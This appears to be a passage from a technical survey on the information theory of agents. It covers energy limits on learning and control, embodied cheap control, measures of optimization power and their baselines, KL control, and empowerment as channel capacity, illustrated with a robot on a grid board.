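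They also gradually gave the agent more influence over the environment in which a 0 always follows a 1. With partial influence, the best agents they found by numerical search remembered only some of the past, and agents that predicted as well as possible extracted less work. Once the actions fully determined the observations, the best predictors could again extract the maximum.

This result concerns agents whose only goal is to extract work, so it doesn't mean that agents in general should forget what they did. Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with other goals to future research. The calculation also assumes ideal, slow processes at a single temperature. At room temperature, even a billion rounds per second of the best policy in the table would produce less than a trillionth of a watt.

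### Control per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi propose *empowerment per joule* as a measure of how efficiently an agent can turn energy into control. Empowerment, the capacity of the channel from actions to later observations, normally ignores what the actions cost. They therefore calculate it for each energy budget E₀:

C(E₀) = max I(A;O),

where O is the later observation, and the maximum covers all ways of choosing actions whose average energy cost is at most E₀. Dividing C(E₀) by E₀ gives bits per joule. The slope of the curve shows how much control an additional joule would buy.

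Suppose each move uses one joule, staying put uses none, and the robot on the wrapping board can observe its final cell. Over two steps, it can end in its starting cell using no energy, in 4 other cells using one joule, and in 8 more using two.

| Average energy for moving | Empowerment | Bits per joule of movement | Bits per joule if idling also uses 1 joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 joules | 0.68 bits | 6.8 | 0.61 |
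| 0.5 joules | 2.20 bits | 4.4 | 1.47 |
| 1 joule | 3.27 bits | 3.3 | 1.64 |
| 1.54 joules | 3.70 bits | 2.4 | 1.46 |

With a strict limit of one move, the robot had 2.32 bits. A budget of one joule on average gives it 3.27 bits, because it can sometimes make two moves and sometimes none.

If only the energy used for movement is counted, control per joule grows without limit as the energy budget shrinks, because staying put sends a signal but uses no energy. Including the robot's idle energy use removes this effect, and the one-joule budget then gives the most control per joule of the four budgets. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy an agent uses, including for sensing and computing, and reporting the idle part separately.

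They also define a matching measure for learning, the number of new bits about the environment that an agent stores per joule. This is at most 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule of heat released at room temperature. An agent can't learn more about its environment than it learns about the data it receives. By a known result in thermodynamics, what it learns about the data can't exceed the total entropy that learning produces, in its memory and as heat. When the agent reuses its memory in a closed cycle, the memory's entropy doesn't change on average, so all of the entropy produced must leave as heat.

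The ceiling disappears if the agent receives blank memory and the energy used to prepare it isn't counted. Takahashi and Hayashi prove this with a register of n zeros and an environment described by n bits. The agent combines each bit of the register with the matching bit of the environment by exclusive-or, which turns the zeros into a copy. Repeating this step would restore the zeros, so it is reversible and can release arbitrarily little heat if done slowly enough. The agent thus learns up to n bits using almost no energy. However, preparing the zeros by clearing n random bits takes at least n kT ln 2 of energy, and counting that energy restores the ceiling.

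For control, Takahashi and Hayashi use the same figure only as a reference value and do not derive it as a limit. They also suggest that learning and control should share one budget of Q/(kT ln 2) bits in repeated operation, where Q is the heat released, but they do not claim that this holds universally.

### When the limits matter

Present computers are far from these limits. In an example about training language models, Takahashi and Hayashi assume hardware that performs 250 billion floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per joule, so each operation uses 4 × 10⁻¹² joules, about 1.4 billion times kT ln 2. The gap per bit is smaller because one operation processes many bits.

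The example compares two models trained on the same text, one with 410 million parameters and the other with a billion. Training the larger model took about 4.4 billion joules more. On a billion tokens (words or parts of words), its better predictions would save about 450 million bits of storage, or 0.1 bits per additional joule. This figure measures something different from the ceiling, which is some 10²¹ times higher. A test text twice as long would double the bits saved, even though the model had learned nothing more.

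In everyday control, the minimum energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information is negligible. Balancing a one-metre stick takes at least 4.5 bits per second, and erasing that many bits requires a minimum of about 10⁻²⁰ watts. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at body temperature. An agent's motors, friction and inefficient circuits will normally exhaust its energy long before Landauer's principle limits what it can do.

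Some processes in living cells operate much closer to the limit. According to Fiderer and colleagues, ribosomes translate genetic code into proteins using an amount of energy within a factor of ten of Landauer's bound for the computation involved. Bennett notes that cells seem to copy DNA into RNA by reactions that are nearly reversible in practice.

The limit also matters for very large searches, where even enormous gains in efficiency make little difference. If testing a code took just one floating-point operation at 4 × 10⁻¹² joules, trying all 128-bit codes would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 250 years. A machine that erased one bit per code at Landauer's minimum would be 1.4 billion times as efficient, but the same energy would only let it search codes 30 bits longer.

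## How bodies and goals narrow an agent's trajectories

Limits on actuators, sensors, computation and energy determine what an agent could do, but it usually does only a small part of that. In 14 steps from a corner of the walled board, the robot can follow about 618 million different trajectories. If its goal is to end in the opposite corner, only 3,432 of them achieve it. A robot whose goal is to stay at its charger visits only one cell, although it could reach any of the 64 in 14 steps.

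The robot has about 6.1 billion possible action sequences but only a tenth as many trajectories, because staying put and driving into a wall both leave it where it was. This part of the narrowing comes from the robot's body and surroundings and doesn't depend on its goal.

### Bodies that make control cheap

*A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) uses such overlaps to work out how small a controller can be. In its model, the policy chooses an action based only on the current sensor reading, and the body counts as part of the world. Two policies are equivalent if, from every state, they lead to each next state with the same probability.

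Suppose the robot on the walled board can sense its cell. A policy gives a probability for each of five actions in each cell. These probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy has 4 free numbers per cell and 256 in all. But in a corner, three of the actions leave the robot in place, so its behaviour there depends on only 2 free numbers. In the other cells along the walls, it depends on 3. The total for the board is therefore 224, which Montúfar and colleagues would call the robot's *embodied behaviour dimension*, d. The reduction can be much greater in a real body, whose sensors give the same reading in many states and whose joints can move only a little in one time step.

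The proof is geometric. With three sensor readings and two actions, a policy consists of three probabilities, one for each reading, so the set of all policies is a solid cube. The chances of each next state depend linearly on the policy, so the set of behaviours is like a shadow of the cube. If d is 2, the shadow is flat, and a hollow cube would cast the same one, so policies on the cube's surface produce every possible behaviour. On each face, one of the three probabilities is 0 or 1, so the agent always responds to that reading with the same action.

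In general, a controller needs one action for each sensor reading plus at most d alternatives across all readings, however many actions the body can perform. Montúfar and colleagues apply this to a type of neural network in which a layer of hidden units connects readings to actions. They prove that such a network can produce every possible behaviour if the number of hidden units is at least the number of readings plus d minus 1.

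A test of the result used a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. Each joint had a sensor and a motor with 16 levels, which allows about 280 trillion sensor readings. By the theory's formulas, a network that could represent every policy would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units. But while the robot walked with a standard gait, only 63 readings were common, and the estimated dimension was 3. The theory therefore predicts that 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units are enough.

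For each size from 1 to 100 hidden units, the researchers trained 100 networks to copy the gait and let each one walk ten times for 30 seconds. The original gait covers 20.6 metres in that time. The best networks came close to this distance at about 65 units.

Much of this saving comes from the gait. The 65 units cover only behaviour that stays within the 63 readings, so they may not be enough if a push puts the robot in an unfamiliar posture. The number 63 also depends on the researchers' decision to keep only the most frequent readings, which made up 80% of the data. They chose that threshold by looking at the data before they ran the tests.

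In other cases the body alone produces the movement. McGeer's Passive Dynamic Walker of 1990 is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope with no controller.

### Surroundings that make decisions easy

Horswill, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, studies how an agent can rely on its surroundings in the same way. His example is Polly, a robot that gave tours of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. He starts from a general-purpose design and replaces its parts with simpler ones. For each replacement, he identifies what must be true of the laboratory for the robot to behave equally well.

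| Fact about the laboratory | What Polly can do as a result |
|---|---|
| Obstacles stand on a flat floor | Judge distance by an object's height in the camera image |
| The carpet is plain and obstacles are not | Treat any visible texture as an obstacle |
| Corridors connect all destinations | Choose a direction only at intersections |
| The corridors form a grid of 4 by 2 | Go north if the goal is to the north, and so on, without planning a route |
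| A robot that is going north soon faces north | Use its own orientation as its memory of where it is heading |

Horswill calls the set of environments in which an agent works its *habitat*. Simplifying an agent often shrinks its habitat, and his analysis shows where the simplified agent will fail. On a patterned carpet, Polly would mistake the floor for an obstacle. Polly's way of judging distance would still work, so a designer would have to replace only the texture detector.

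General-purpose designs also rely on their surroundings more than they seem to. A robot with two cameras can measure distance by matching points in the two images, but a plain carpet has no distinct points to match. If the robot assumes that the floor is flat wherever it can't match points, it may drive off a cliff with a plain surface.

Agents create much of this helpful structure themselves. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, give the example of a hospital, where nobody can see whether a surface is sterile. The staff wash their hands and disinfect rooms routinely instead of checking for germs, and they would continue even if the hospital had no patients for a while. Having plenty of bowls in a kitchen likewise saves the cook from scheduling their use. Such arrangements keep the world within a small set of states in which simple policies work.

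### Systems that return to a target

A goal narrows an agent's trajectories further, and an agent pursuing one can often recover when something pushes it off course. *The ground of optimization* uses both properties to define optimization without separating the agent from its world. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any state in a large set, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

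One example is a computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Another is a team of builders with a plan and materials, who will rebuild a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls are not an example, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. Neither is a satellite, which stays in a new orbit if pushed into it. A bottle cap isn't one either, because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a drop that is already outside, so its target set is no smaller than its basin.

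On the walled board, the fixed plan of seven moves left and seven down reduces entropy as much as alternating between left and down, provided nobody disturbs the robot. If someone carries the robot to the middle of the board after its tenth move, the last four moves of the plan won't take it to the corner, but a robot that keeps alternating will still get there.

A system needs neither a mind nor a sensor to meet this definition. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets it, as does a tree, which can grow back after someone cuts it down. These systems differ in which disturbances they can recover from. A robot in the valley whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. But the robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, since changing a few bits in its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the top.

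### How small a target the agent hits

The definition of an optimizing system doesn't fix how much smaller the target set must be. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a way to put a number on this. List all possible outcomes in order of preference, and find the share that are at least as good as the one that occurred. Then

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

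The second-best of eight outcomes therefore counts as 2 bits. If the robot prefers cells closer to the opposite corner, reaching that corner counts as 6 bits. Stopping one cell short counts as 4.4 bits, because 3 of the 64 cells are at least that good.

The measure depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so a small improvement can count the same as an enormous one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version that accounts for the size of the difference, but finds a problem with each candidate. One candidate measures each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome, so adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening can bring the agent's score arbitrarily close to zero.

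A single outcome also can't distinguish skill from luck, since a robot that moves at random will occasionally reach the corner. Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that some optimizer was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that this inference depends on what optimizers usually achieve. If any optimizer would have managed at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts. Another commenter notes that the measure doesn't account for the number of attempts, so an agent that opens a safe with its first code gets the same score as one that opens it after trying a billion.

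### Paying to depart from undirected behaviour

*KL control* compares whole trajectories with those that would occur if nobody steered. Todorov (2009) defines the cost of one step from state x as

q(x) + D(u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)).

Here q(x) is the cost of being in state x, p gives the probabilities of the next state without control, and u gives the probabilities that the agent brings about. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that the second term is necessary because, without it, the agent could choose to land in the best state with certainty. The term also rules out moves that are impossible under p, because the divergence is infinite if u allows them.

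The per-step divergences add up to the divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled distributions of whole trajectories. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) shows that the lowest achievable total cost is the negative log of the average of e^(−state costs) over uncontrolled trajectories. Ortega and Braun's penalty for departing from a default policy has the same form.

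The best policy multiplies the uncontrolled probability of each next state x′ by a number z(x′) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) calls z the *desirability* of a state. z equals e^(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost from that state onwards. Because the equation for z is linear, these problems are much easier to solve than most planning problems.

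Suppose that an undirected robot picks each of its five actions with equal probability, and that the only state cost is an infinite one for not being in the opposite corner after 14 steps. The desirability of a cell is then the probability that the undirected robot would get from there to the corner in the time left. If the controlled robot still needs r moves right and u moves up, its best policy is to go right with probability r/(r + u). All 3,432 successful trajectories are then equally likely, and the total cost in bits is

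log₂(5¹⁴/3,432) = 20.8.

Always taking the same route requires 32.5 bits, because the robot also gives up the choice between routes. If the penalty for missing the corner is finite, going there may not be worthwhile. The robot arrives 95% of the time if the penalty is 25 bits, but only 1.8% of the time if it is 15 bits.

The bit count reflects how unlikely a trajectory is, not how much energy it takes. Standing still in the middle of the board for 14 steps also requires 32.5 bits, because the undirected robot would almost certainly have moved.

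### Why the baseline matters

Reaching the opposite corner has counted as both 6 bits and 20.8 bits. The main objection to these measures is that every figure depends on a baseline, which is an assumption about what would have happened without the goal.

| Baseline for the 14 steps | Chance of ending in the opposite corner | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every final cell is equally likely | 1 in 64 | 6.0 |
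| Every action sequence is equally likely | 1 in 1.8 million | 20.8 |
| Every trajectory is equally likely | 1 in 180,000 | 17.5 |
| The robot moves right or up at random | 1 in 4.8 | 2.3 |
| The robot stays where it is | none | infinite |

The number of bits also depends on the horizon. After 100 random actions instead of 14, the robot is in the opposite corner about one time in 77, so being there counts as only 6.3 bits.

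Even comparisons between agents depend on the baseline. Suppose a second robot wants to end in the corner where it started. If the baseline treats every final cell as equally likely, its success counts as 6 bits, the same as the first robot's. If the baseline is random actions, its success counts as only 3.3 bits and the first robot's as 20.8, because a robot that moves at random often ends up near its start.

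A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls finding the default distribution, the baseline for measuring optimization, "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but a baseline that reflects this difference must already include what makes some goals harder than others. The commenter also imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as far more optimization.

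Another commenter replies that Yudkowsky's measure is supposed to depend on beliefs. It expresses how surprising an outcome would be to someone who thought no optimizer was present. This makes the measure coherent, but the result then depends on the observer's expectations as well as the agent. To compare agents fairly, the observer has to choose a baseline before seeing the results, and should check whether another reasonable baseline would reverse the ranking.

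### Losing bits over a distance

Once the baseline is fixed, one can follow an agent's influence through a chain of effects. The "bits of optimization" at each stage are the KL divergence from the baseline distribution to the actual one. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. If tipping the box onto its side and shaking it leaves the marble equally likely to be in any of the 4 lowest slots, this applies 2 bits of optimization.

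A theorem states that the number of bits can only stay the same or fall from one stage to the next. Let M₁ be one stage and M₂ the next, and suppose that M₂ depends on M₁ in the same way with or without the agent. The divergence for the two stages together can be split up in two ways:

D(M₁) + D(M₂|M₁) = D(M₂) + D(M₁|M₂).

The term D(M₂|M₁) is zero because the world responds to M₁ in the same way in both cases. The term D(M₁|M₂) can't be negative, so D(M₂) is at most D(M₁).

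With random actions as the baseline, a robot that follows one fixed route to the opposite corner applies 32.5 bits to its actions but only 20.8 bits to its final cell. It loses 11.7 bits because 3,432 routes lead to that corner. A robot that chooses among those routes at random loses no bits.

The theorem seems to limit what an agent can do from afar. If a video game accepts 10,000 on-or-off inputs per second, a player can make 36 million binary choices in an hour. The player can guarantee an outcome only if the baseline, random key presses, would produce it with probability at least 2^(−36,000,000).

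But a player who walks away from the game presses no keys. If that is the baseline, even a single key press has infinite divergence, so the theorem sets no limit. The limit does hold when the baseline is random key presses, but it is nearly trivial because any particular series of inputs has at least that chance of occurring at random.

Applying the theorem also takes care when the agent can observe the world. Take the agent that wants to set a random bit to 0 by flipping it or leaving it alone. If it can see the bit, it flips half the time, just as a coin-tossing agent would, so its actions alone show 0 bits of optimization. Yet the final bit is always 0, which is 1 bit of optimization. The theorem doesn't apply to the actions alone because the sighted agent flips only when the bit is 1, so its flips always produce 0, while a coin-tossing agent's flips can produce either value. The theorem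 does apply if the first stage includes both the action and the original bit. The divergence at that stage is 1 bit, which is the information the agent's action carries about the original bit.

### Goal or mechanism?

These measures take the agent's goal as given, but an observer may not know whether a system has one. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test that compares two kinds of explanation for a system's trajectory. A *device* follows a rule that links its current input and recent history to an action. An *agent* usually takes one of the best actions for some goal. The observer calculates how probable the trajectory is under each explanation, averaging over many possible devices or goals, and then updates from even odds using Bayes' rule.

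The test used a simulated object moving through a maze with four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted only to what was in front of them and to their own last move. The table shows how many bits it takes to encode the trajectory under each explanation. Fewer bits mean a better explanation, and each bit saved doubles the odds in its favour.

| Trajectory | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Better explanation |
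|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away | 121 | 104 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | device, with a probability of 92% |

The agent in the third trajectory is inefficient but still looks like an agent, because a simple reactive rule explains its path through the maze even less well than the agent explanation does. The fourth trajectory looks like an agent's only if the observer allows the goal to change. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation takes 133 bits, and the device explanation is shorter.

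An object that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, because a simple rule predicts its moves better than a desire to avoid walls does. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a coin that always lands heads, which we can explain without supposing that the coin wants anything.

The test shows which description works better, not what is inside the system. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network can play well without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe.

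The result also depends on which explanations the observer considers. An object heading for an empty cell might look like a device because none of the four goals fits. If the observer considers every possible program and ignores computing time, some devices will be programs that simulate agents. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, roughly the length of the simulator. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by giving less weight to slow programs.

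An observer who can change the surroundings can learn more than one who only watches. On the empty walled board, a robot that alternates between left and down behaves like one that is trying to reach the bottom-left corner and prefers that route. If the observer places an L-shaped barrier that blocks both left and down, the first robot gets stuck and the second goes around it.

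## Empowerment: control measured as channel capacity

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because owning one gives them more options. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment, the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations, as a measure of such options:

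E = max I(A₁…Aₙ; S).

Here A₁…Aₙ are the agent's next n actions and S is the sensor reading that follows them. The calculation starts from a particular state of the world, so each state has its own empowerment.

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. A robot that never moves has the same two-step empowerment as one that wanders around the board. Zero empowerment means that nothing the agent does will make a difference it can perceive, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

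In a deterministic world, the actions leave no uncertainty about the reading, so the mutual information equals the reading's entropy. That entropy is largest, at log₂ N bits, when all N reachable readings are equally likely. For the robot taking two steps on the wrapping board, this maximum is 3.70 bits.

### How each limit enters the formula

Limits on actions and energy reduce the channel's inputs, noise blurs the link between input and output, and a coarse sensor merges outcomes.

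| Limit on the robot | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|
| None | 3.70 bits |
| It can move only left and right | 2.32 bits |
| It has energy for only one move | 2.32 bits |
| Its motors fail for both steps one time in ten, leaving it in place | 3.23 bits |
| Its sensor gives no reading one time in ten | 3.33 bits |
| Its sensor reports only the row | 2.32 bits |
| Its sensor detects only a mark on the floor, two cells away | 1 bit |

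A motor failure reduces empowerment more than a missing reading does, because the failure looks the same as a decision to stay put, whereas a blank reading is easy to recognise. With the row sensor, the robot can still reach 13 cells, but they lie in only five rows, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

The energy limit in the table is strict because it excludes every action sequence that exceeds the agent's initial energy budget. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) calls the remaining capacity *feasible empowerment*. Takahashi and Hayashi's empowerment per joule limits average energy instead.

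Acting and sensing also depend on each other. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Klyubin's group put a box in a grid world and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent could sense it. The same dependence appears if a box stands in the cell to the right of the robot on the wrapping board.

| The box | Outcomes after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can push it and sense it | 16 | 4.00 bits |
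| The robot can push it but not sense it | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| The robot can't push it, whether or not it can sense it | 11 | 3.46 bits |

A robot that senses the box can tell standing still from going right and then back, because the second sequence moves the box. If the box can't move, sensing it doesn't increase the robot's empowerment.

Csaky proves that an agent's empowerment over its observations can't exceed its empowerment over the state of the world when the sensor's settings are fixed. This limit doesn't apply if the agent can write to its own sensor. For example, a robot that can make its camera show any of 1,024 test pictures has 10 bits of control over what it sees, even if it can't affect anything else.

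### What the agent believes it can do

When an agent doesn't know which state it is in, its empowerment depends on whose information is used to calculate it. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish three versions. *Objective empowerment* uses the true probabilities of what follows each action, and *subjective empowerment* uses the probabilities the agent believes in. Someone who presses a disconnected lift button, believing it works, has one bit of subjective empowerment and no objective empowerment. *True empowerment*, which Wilson and colleagues have no way to calculate, is what the agent can actually do, given its beliefs and preferences.

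A T-shaped maze illustrates the subjective version. There is cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave, and every later action gives the same observation.

- At the start, the agent has 1 bit. Left and right each lead to cheese or shock with equal probability, so to the agent they are the same action, and it can choose only between an arm and the cue.
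- In an arm, it has 0 bits.
- After seeing the cue, it has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because its three actions now lead to three different observations it can predict.

Someone who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.58 bits from the start. The cue tells the agent which effect each action has, without changing those effects. Philippe Capdepuy proved in 2010 that, in general, merging states that an agent can't tell apart never raises its average empowerment and usually lowers it.

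Uncertainty in an agent's model lowers its calculated empowerment just as real noise does, so an agent tends to gain subjective empowerment as it learns about its world. It may also avoid places it knows little about. Salge and colleagues leave open how an agent should distinguish its own uncertainty from real noise.

Preferences also matter. A footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball anywhere but will only shoot. Wilson and colleagues call the range of possible kicks *potential* empowerment and the range the player would use *actual* empowerment. An agent that always visits the cue and then takes the cheese has zero actual empowerment, although it gets what it wants every time.

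In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between potential and effective empowerment. Effective empowerment is the information an agent's behaviour actually transmits. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to a mountain peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one that maximises effective empowerment walks down different trails on different occasions. They point out that many methods for training agents to acquire varied skills maximise the effective kind, although some of the methods' designers just call it "empowerment".

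### Fixed plans and feedback

Klyubin and colleagues' definition covers only action sequences that the agent chooses in advance. Letting the agent respond to what it sees can change the capacity, and so can the choice of output. Suppose a coin lands at random, and the agent sees which side is up and then either turns the coin over or leaves it.

| What the agent chooses | Output of the channel | Capacity |
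|---|---|---|
| An action, before the toss | The coin's final side | 0 bits |
| An action, before the toss | The result of the toss and the final side | 1 bit |
| A policy that can depend on the toss | The coin's final side | 1 bit |

In the second row, a blind agent gets credit for deciding whether the coin turns over, even though it can't choose heads. Only the agent in the third row can produce the side it wants.

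When actions respond to observations, mutual information can overstate an agent's influence. An agent that repeats each of the world's coin tosses as its next action shares 9 bits with the world over ten steps but affects nothing. Capdepuy therefore replaced mutual information with *directed information*:

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information the actions so far give about the latest observation, beyond what earlier observations gave. For the agent that repeats coin tosses, every term is zero.

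*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses directed information, with the whole trajectory as the output. The result is never smaller than in Klyubin and colleagues' version, where the output is the final state. Choosing a route now counts as control, so the robot's 25 two-step action sequences produce 25 different trajectories and give it 4.64 bits instead of 3.70. Salge and colleagues expected that feedback would make little difference in most settings but would greatly increase the computation.

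### Computation is missing from the measure

The maximum in the definition covers every way of choosing actions, including ways the agent could never work out. For example, the machine described earlier outputs a million-bit message if the agent enters a 50-bit password. Given the machine's actual state, the agent can reach about 2^1,000,000 outputs, so its empowerment is a million bits even if it doesn't know the password. Averaging the channel over the passwords the agent considers possible corrects this and reduces the agent's empowerment to about a billionth of a bit.

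Suppose a sign now shows the password scrambled by a one-way function that gives every password a different output. Only one password fits the sign, so even the corrected measure returns to a million bits. An agent that can't undo the scrambling can still do no better than guess. The measure doesn't reflect this obstacle because, as at the vault, the agent lacks computation rather than information.

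One remedy is to take the maximum over a smaller set of policies. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) note that limits on an agent's actions, computation or memory all reduce this set and so the agent's empowerment. But the set is hard to choose. A policy with the right password built in is short and fast, so a limit on size or speed doesn't exclude it, just as bounded optimality allows a program that already contains the vault's code. The set would have to exclude policies that the agent can run but can't find.

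Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each additional step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. In a deterministic world, an agent can avoid listing every sequence by tracking the states it can reach, and the board has at most 64 states.

With noise, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

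1. Start with all action sequences equally likely.
2. For each sequence, calculate the KL divergence between the outcomes it produces and the average outcomes of all sequences.
3. Multiply the sequence's probability by 2 to the power of that divergence, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. Repeat until the mutual information stops rising.

Sequences with distinctive outcomes become more likely. For the robot without noise, the first round raises the information from 3.54 bits to its maximum of 3.70 bits. For long horizons, Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that extends only the few sequences that contribute most.

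### Estimating empowerment in continuous systems

If an agent can set a position to any real number and read it back exactly, each setting can carry unlimited information, and its empowerment is infinite. Rounding positions to a grid avoids this but can make the agent's control seem to vary with its starting position when it doesn't. Suppose an agent can move 0.2 units in either direction, and its position is then rounded to the nearest whole number. It seems to have two possible outcomes if it starts at 1.5 but only one if it starts at 1.0.

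Most recent work assumes noise instead. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) follows a common recipe:

1. Choose which components of the future state count.
2. Find the trajectory that the system would follow without control, and calculate how a small change in each action would alter the chosen components. This replaces the real dynamics with a linear approximation.
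3. Add normally distributed (Gaussian) noise to those components, and limit the average power of the actions, meaning their average squared size.
4. Separate the resulting matrix into independent channels, and divide the power among them.

If channel i amplifies power by a factor gᵢ relative to the noise, and the agent puts power Pᵢ into it, the total capacity is

Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ).

The best way to divide power among the channels is called *water-filling*. The agent puts all its power into the strongest channel until a little more would add as much capacity in the next one, and then shares additional power between them. If two channels have gains of 4 and 1, the agent gives the first 0.75 units of power to the stronger channel and divides the rest equally between the two.

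| Total power | State with gains of 4 and 1 | State with a single gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.00 bit | 1.12 bits |
| 2.75 | 2.00 bits | 1.94 bits |
| 10.75 | 3.58 bits | 2.89 bits |

A weak agent is more empowered in the state with a single strong channel than in the state with two, but the order reverses for a powerful agent. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum. A controller that always moved towards higher empowerment swung the pendulum up and balanced it upright, although nobody had given it that goal. With a stronger motor, the controller could instead leave the pendulum hanging, because it had enough force to reach other positions from there.

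*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes the classical controller of this kind. The controller estimates the empowerment of the current state, pushes the system in the direction that increases empowerment, and repeats until the system settles.

The approximation blurs sudden changes in what an agent can do, such as when a box comes within reach, and its average power limit is a poor model of a motor with a fixed maximum force. *C-STEP* (2026) removes the noise for deterministic agents. A small amount of noise that is the same size everywhere subtracts the same number from every state's capacity, so the remaining term is enough to rank the states. However, that term doesn't measure how many outcomes the agent can distinguish.

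### Plasticity and the shared budget

Information also flows from the world to the agent. Abel and colleagues define an agent's *plasticity* as the directed information from its observations to its actions, which is zero for an agent that follows a fixed plan.

The agent and its environment each respond to the history so far, so the same definition applies to both. An agent's plasticity is its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob is Bob's plasticity. More chips give Alice more possible bets, which increases both her empowerment and how much Bob can respond to her.

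The two flows share a budget. By a conservation law that J. L. and P. C. Massey published in 2005, the directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between all actions and all observations. That total can't exceed the entropy of either series, so over n steps

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n × min(log₂|A|, log₂|O|),

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (Abel and colleagues' printed formula counts the steps from a to b as b − a instead of b − a + 1, which would leave no budget for a single step.)

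With two possible actions and two possible observations, empowerment and plasticity can total at most 10 bits over ten steps. If the agent acts at random and each observation copies the action before it, empowerment is the full 10 bits. If each observation is a coin toss and the agent's next action copies it, plasticity is 9 bits, because the first action comes before any observation.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In the first room, the lamp switches at random. The mouse's control then increases from room to room until it is complete in the last. The mouse can learn most from the lamp in the first room, where it has no control. Partial control gives few bits of empowerment. If the lever sets a lamp half the time and a coin toss sets it otherwise, the lamp ends up as the mouse intended three times in four, but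 the channel capacity is only 0.19 bits.

This budget applies to the information that a particular agent and environment actually exchange. It doesn't restrict potential empowerment in the same way, since a mouse that sits watching the first lamp could still walk to the last room. Plasticity also doesn't cover everything people would call learning. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, even one that reads a map for the first time and follows it, because the map could not have been different. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how observations influence the agent's memory or beliefs instead.

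Csaky proves a related limit in a working draft. If everything that links an agent's actions and observations passes through an interface that holds b bits, the two flows total at most b bits. The agent can escape this trade-off by widening the interface or by using separate channels for sensing and acting.

### Control over things that don't matter

Empowerment weights every distinguishable outcome equally. If the robot could also switch 20 lamps on or off by radio, its two-step empowerment would rise from 3.70 to 23.70 bits. Losing its wheels would then reduce its empowerment by less than a sixth, even if it needed to reach its charger and had no use for the lamps.

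Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this effect has no upper limit. A machine that chooses an interface for a person by maximising empowerment can choose one with endless irrelevant settings over one that lets the person attain every goal they might have. An agent needs some empowerment to be able to attain many different goals, but having it doesn't guarantee that the agent can attain any of them.

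In an example from Csaky's draft, an agent can either inspect a hidden 4-bit quantity that its task depends on or gain control of an unrelated 8-bit display. An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the display. It then has to guess the hidden quantity and is right one time in 16.

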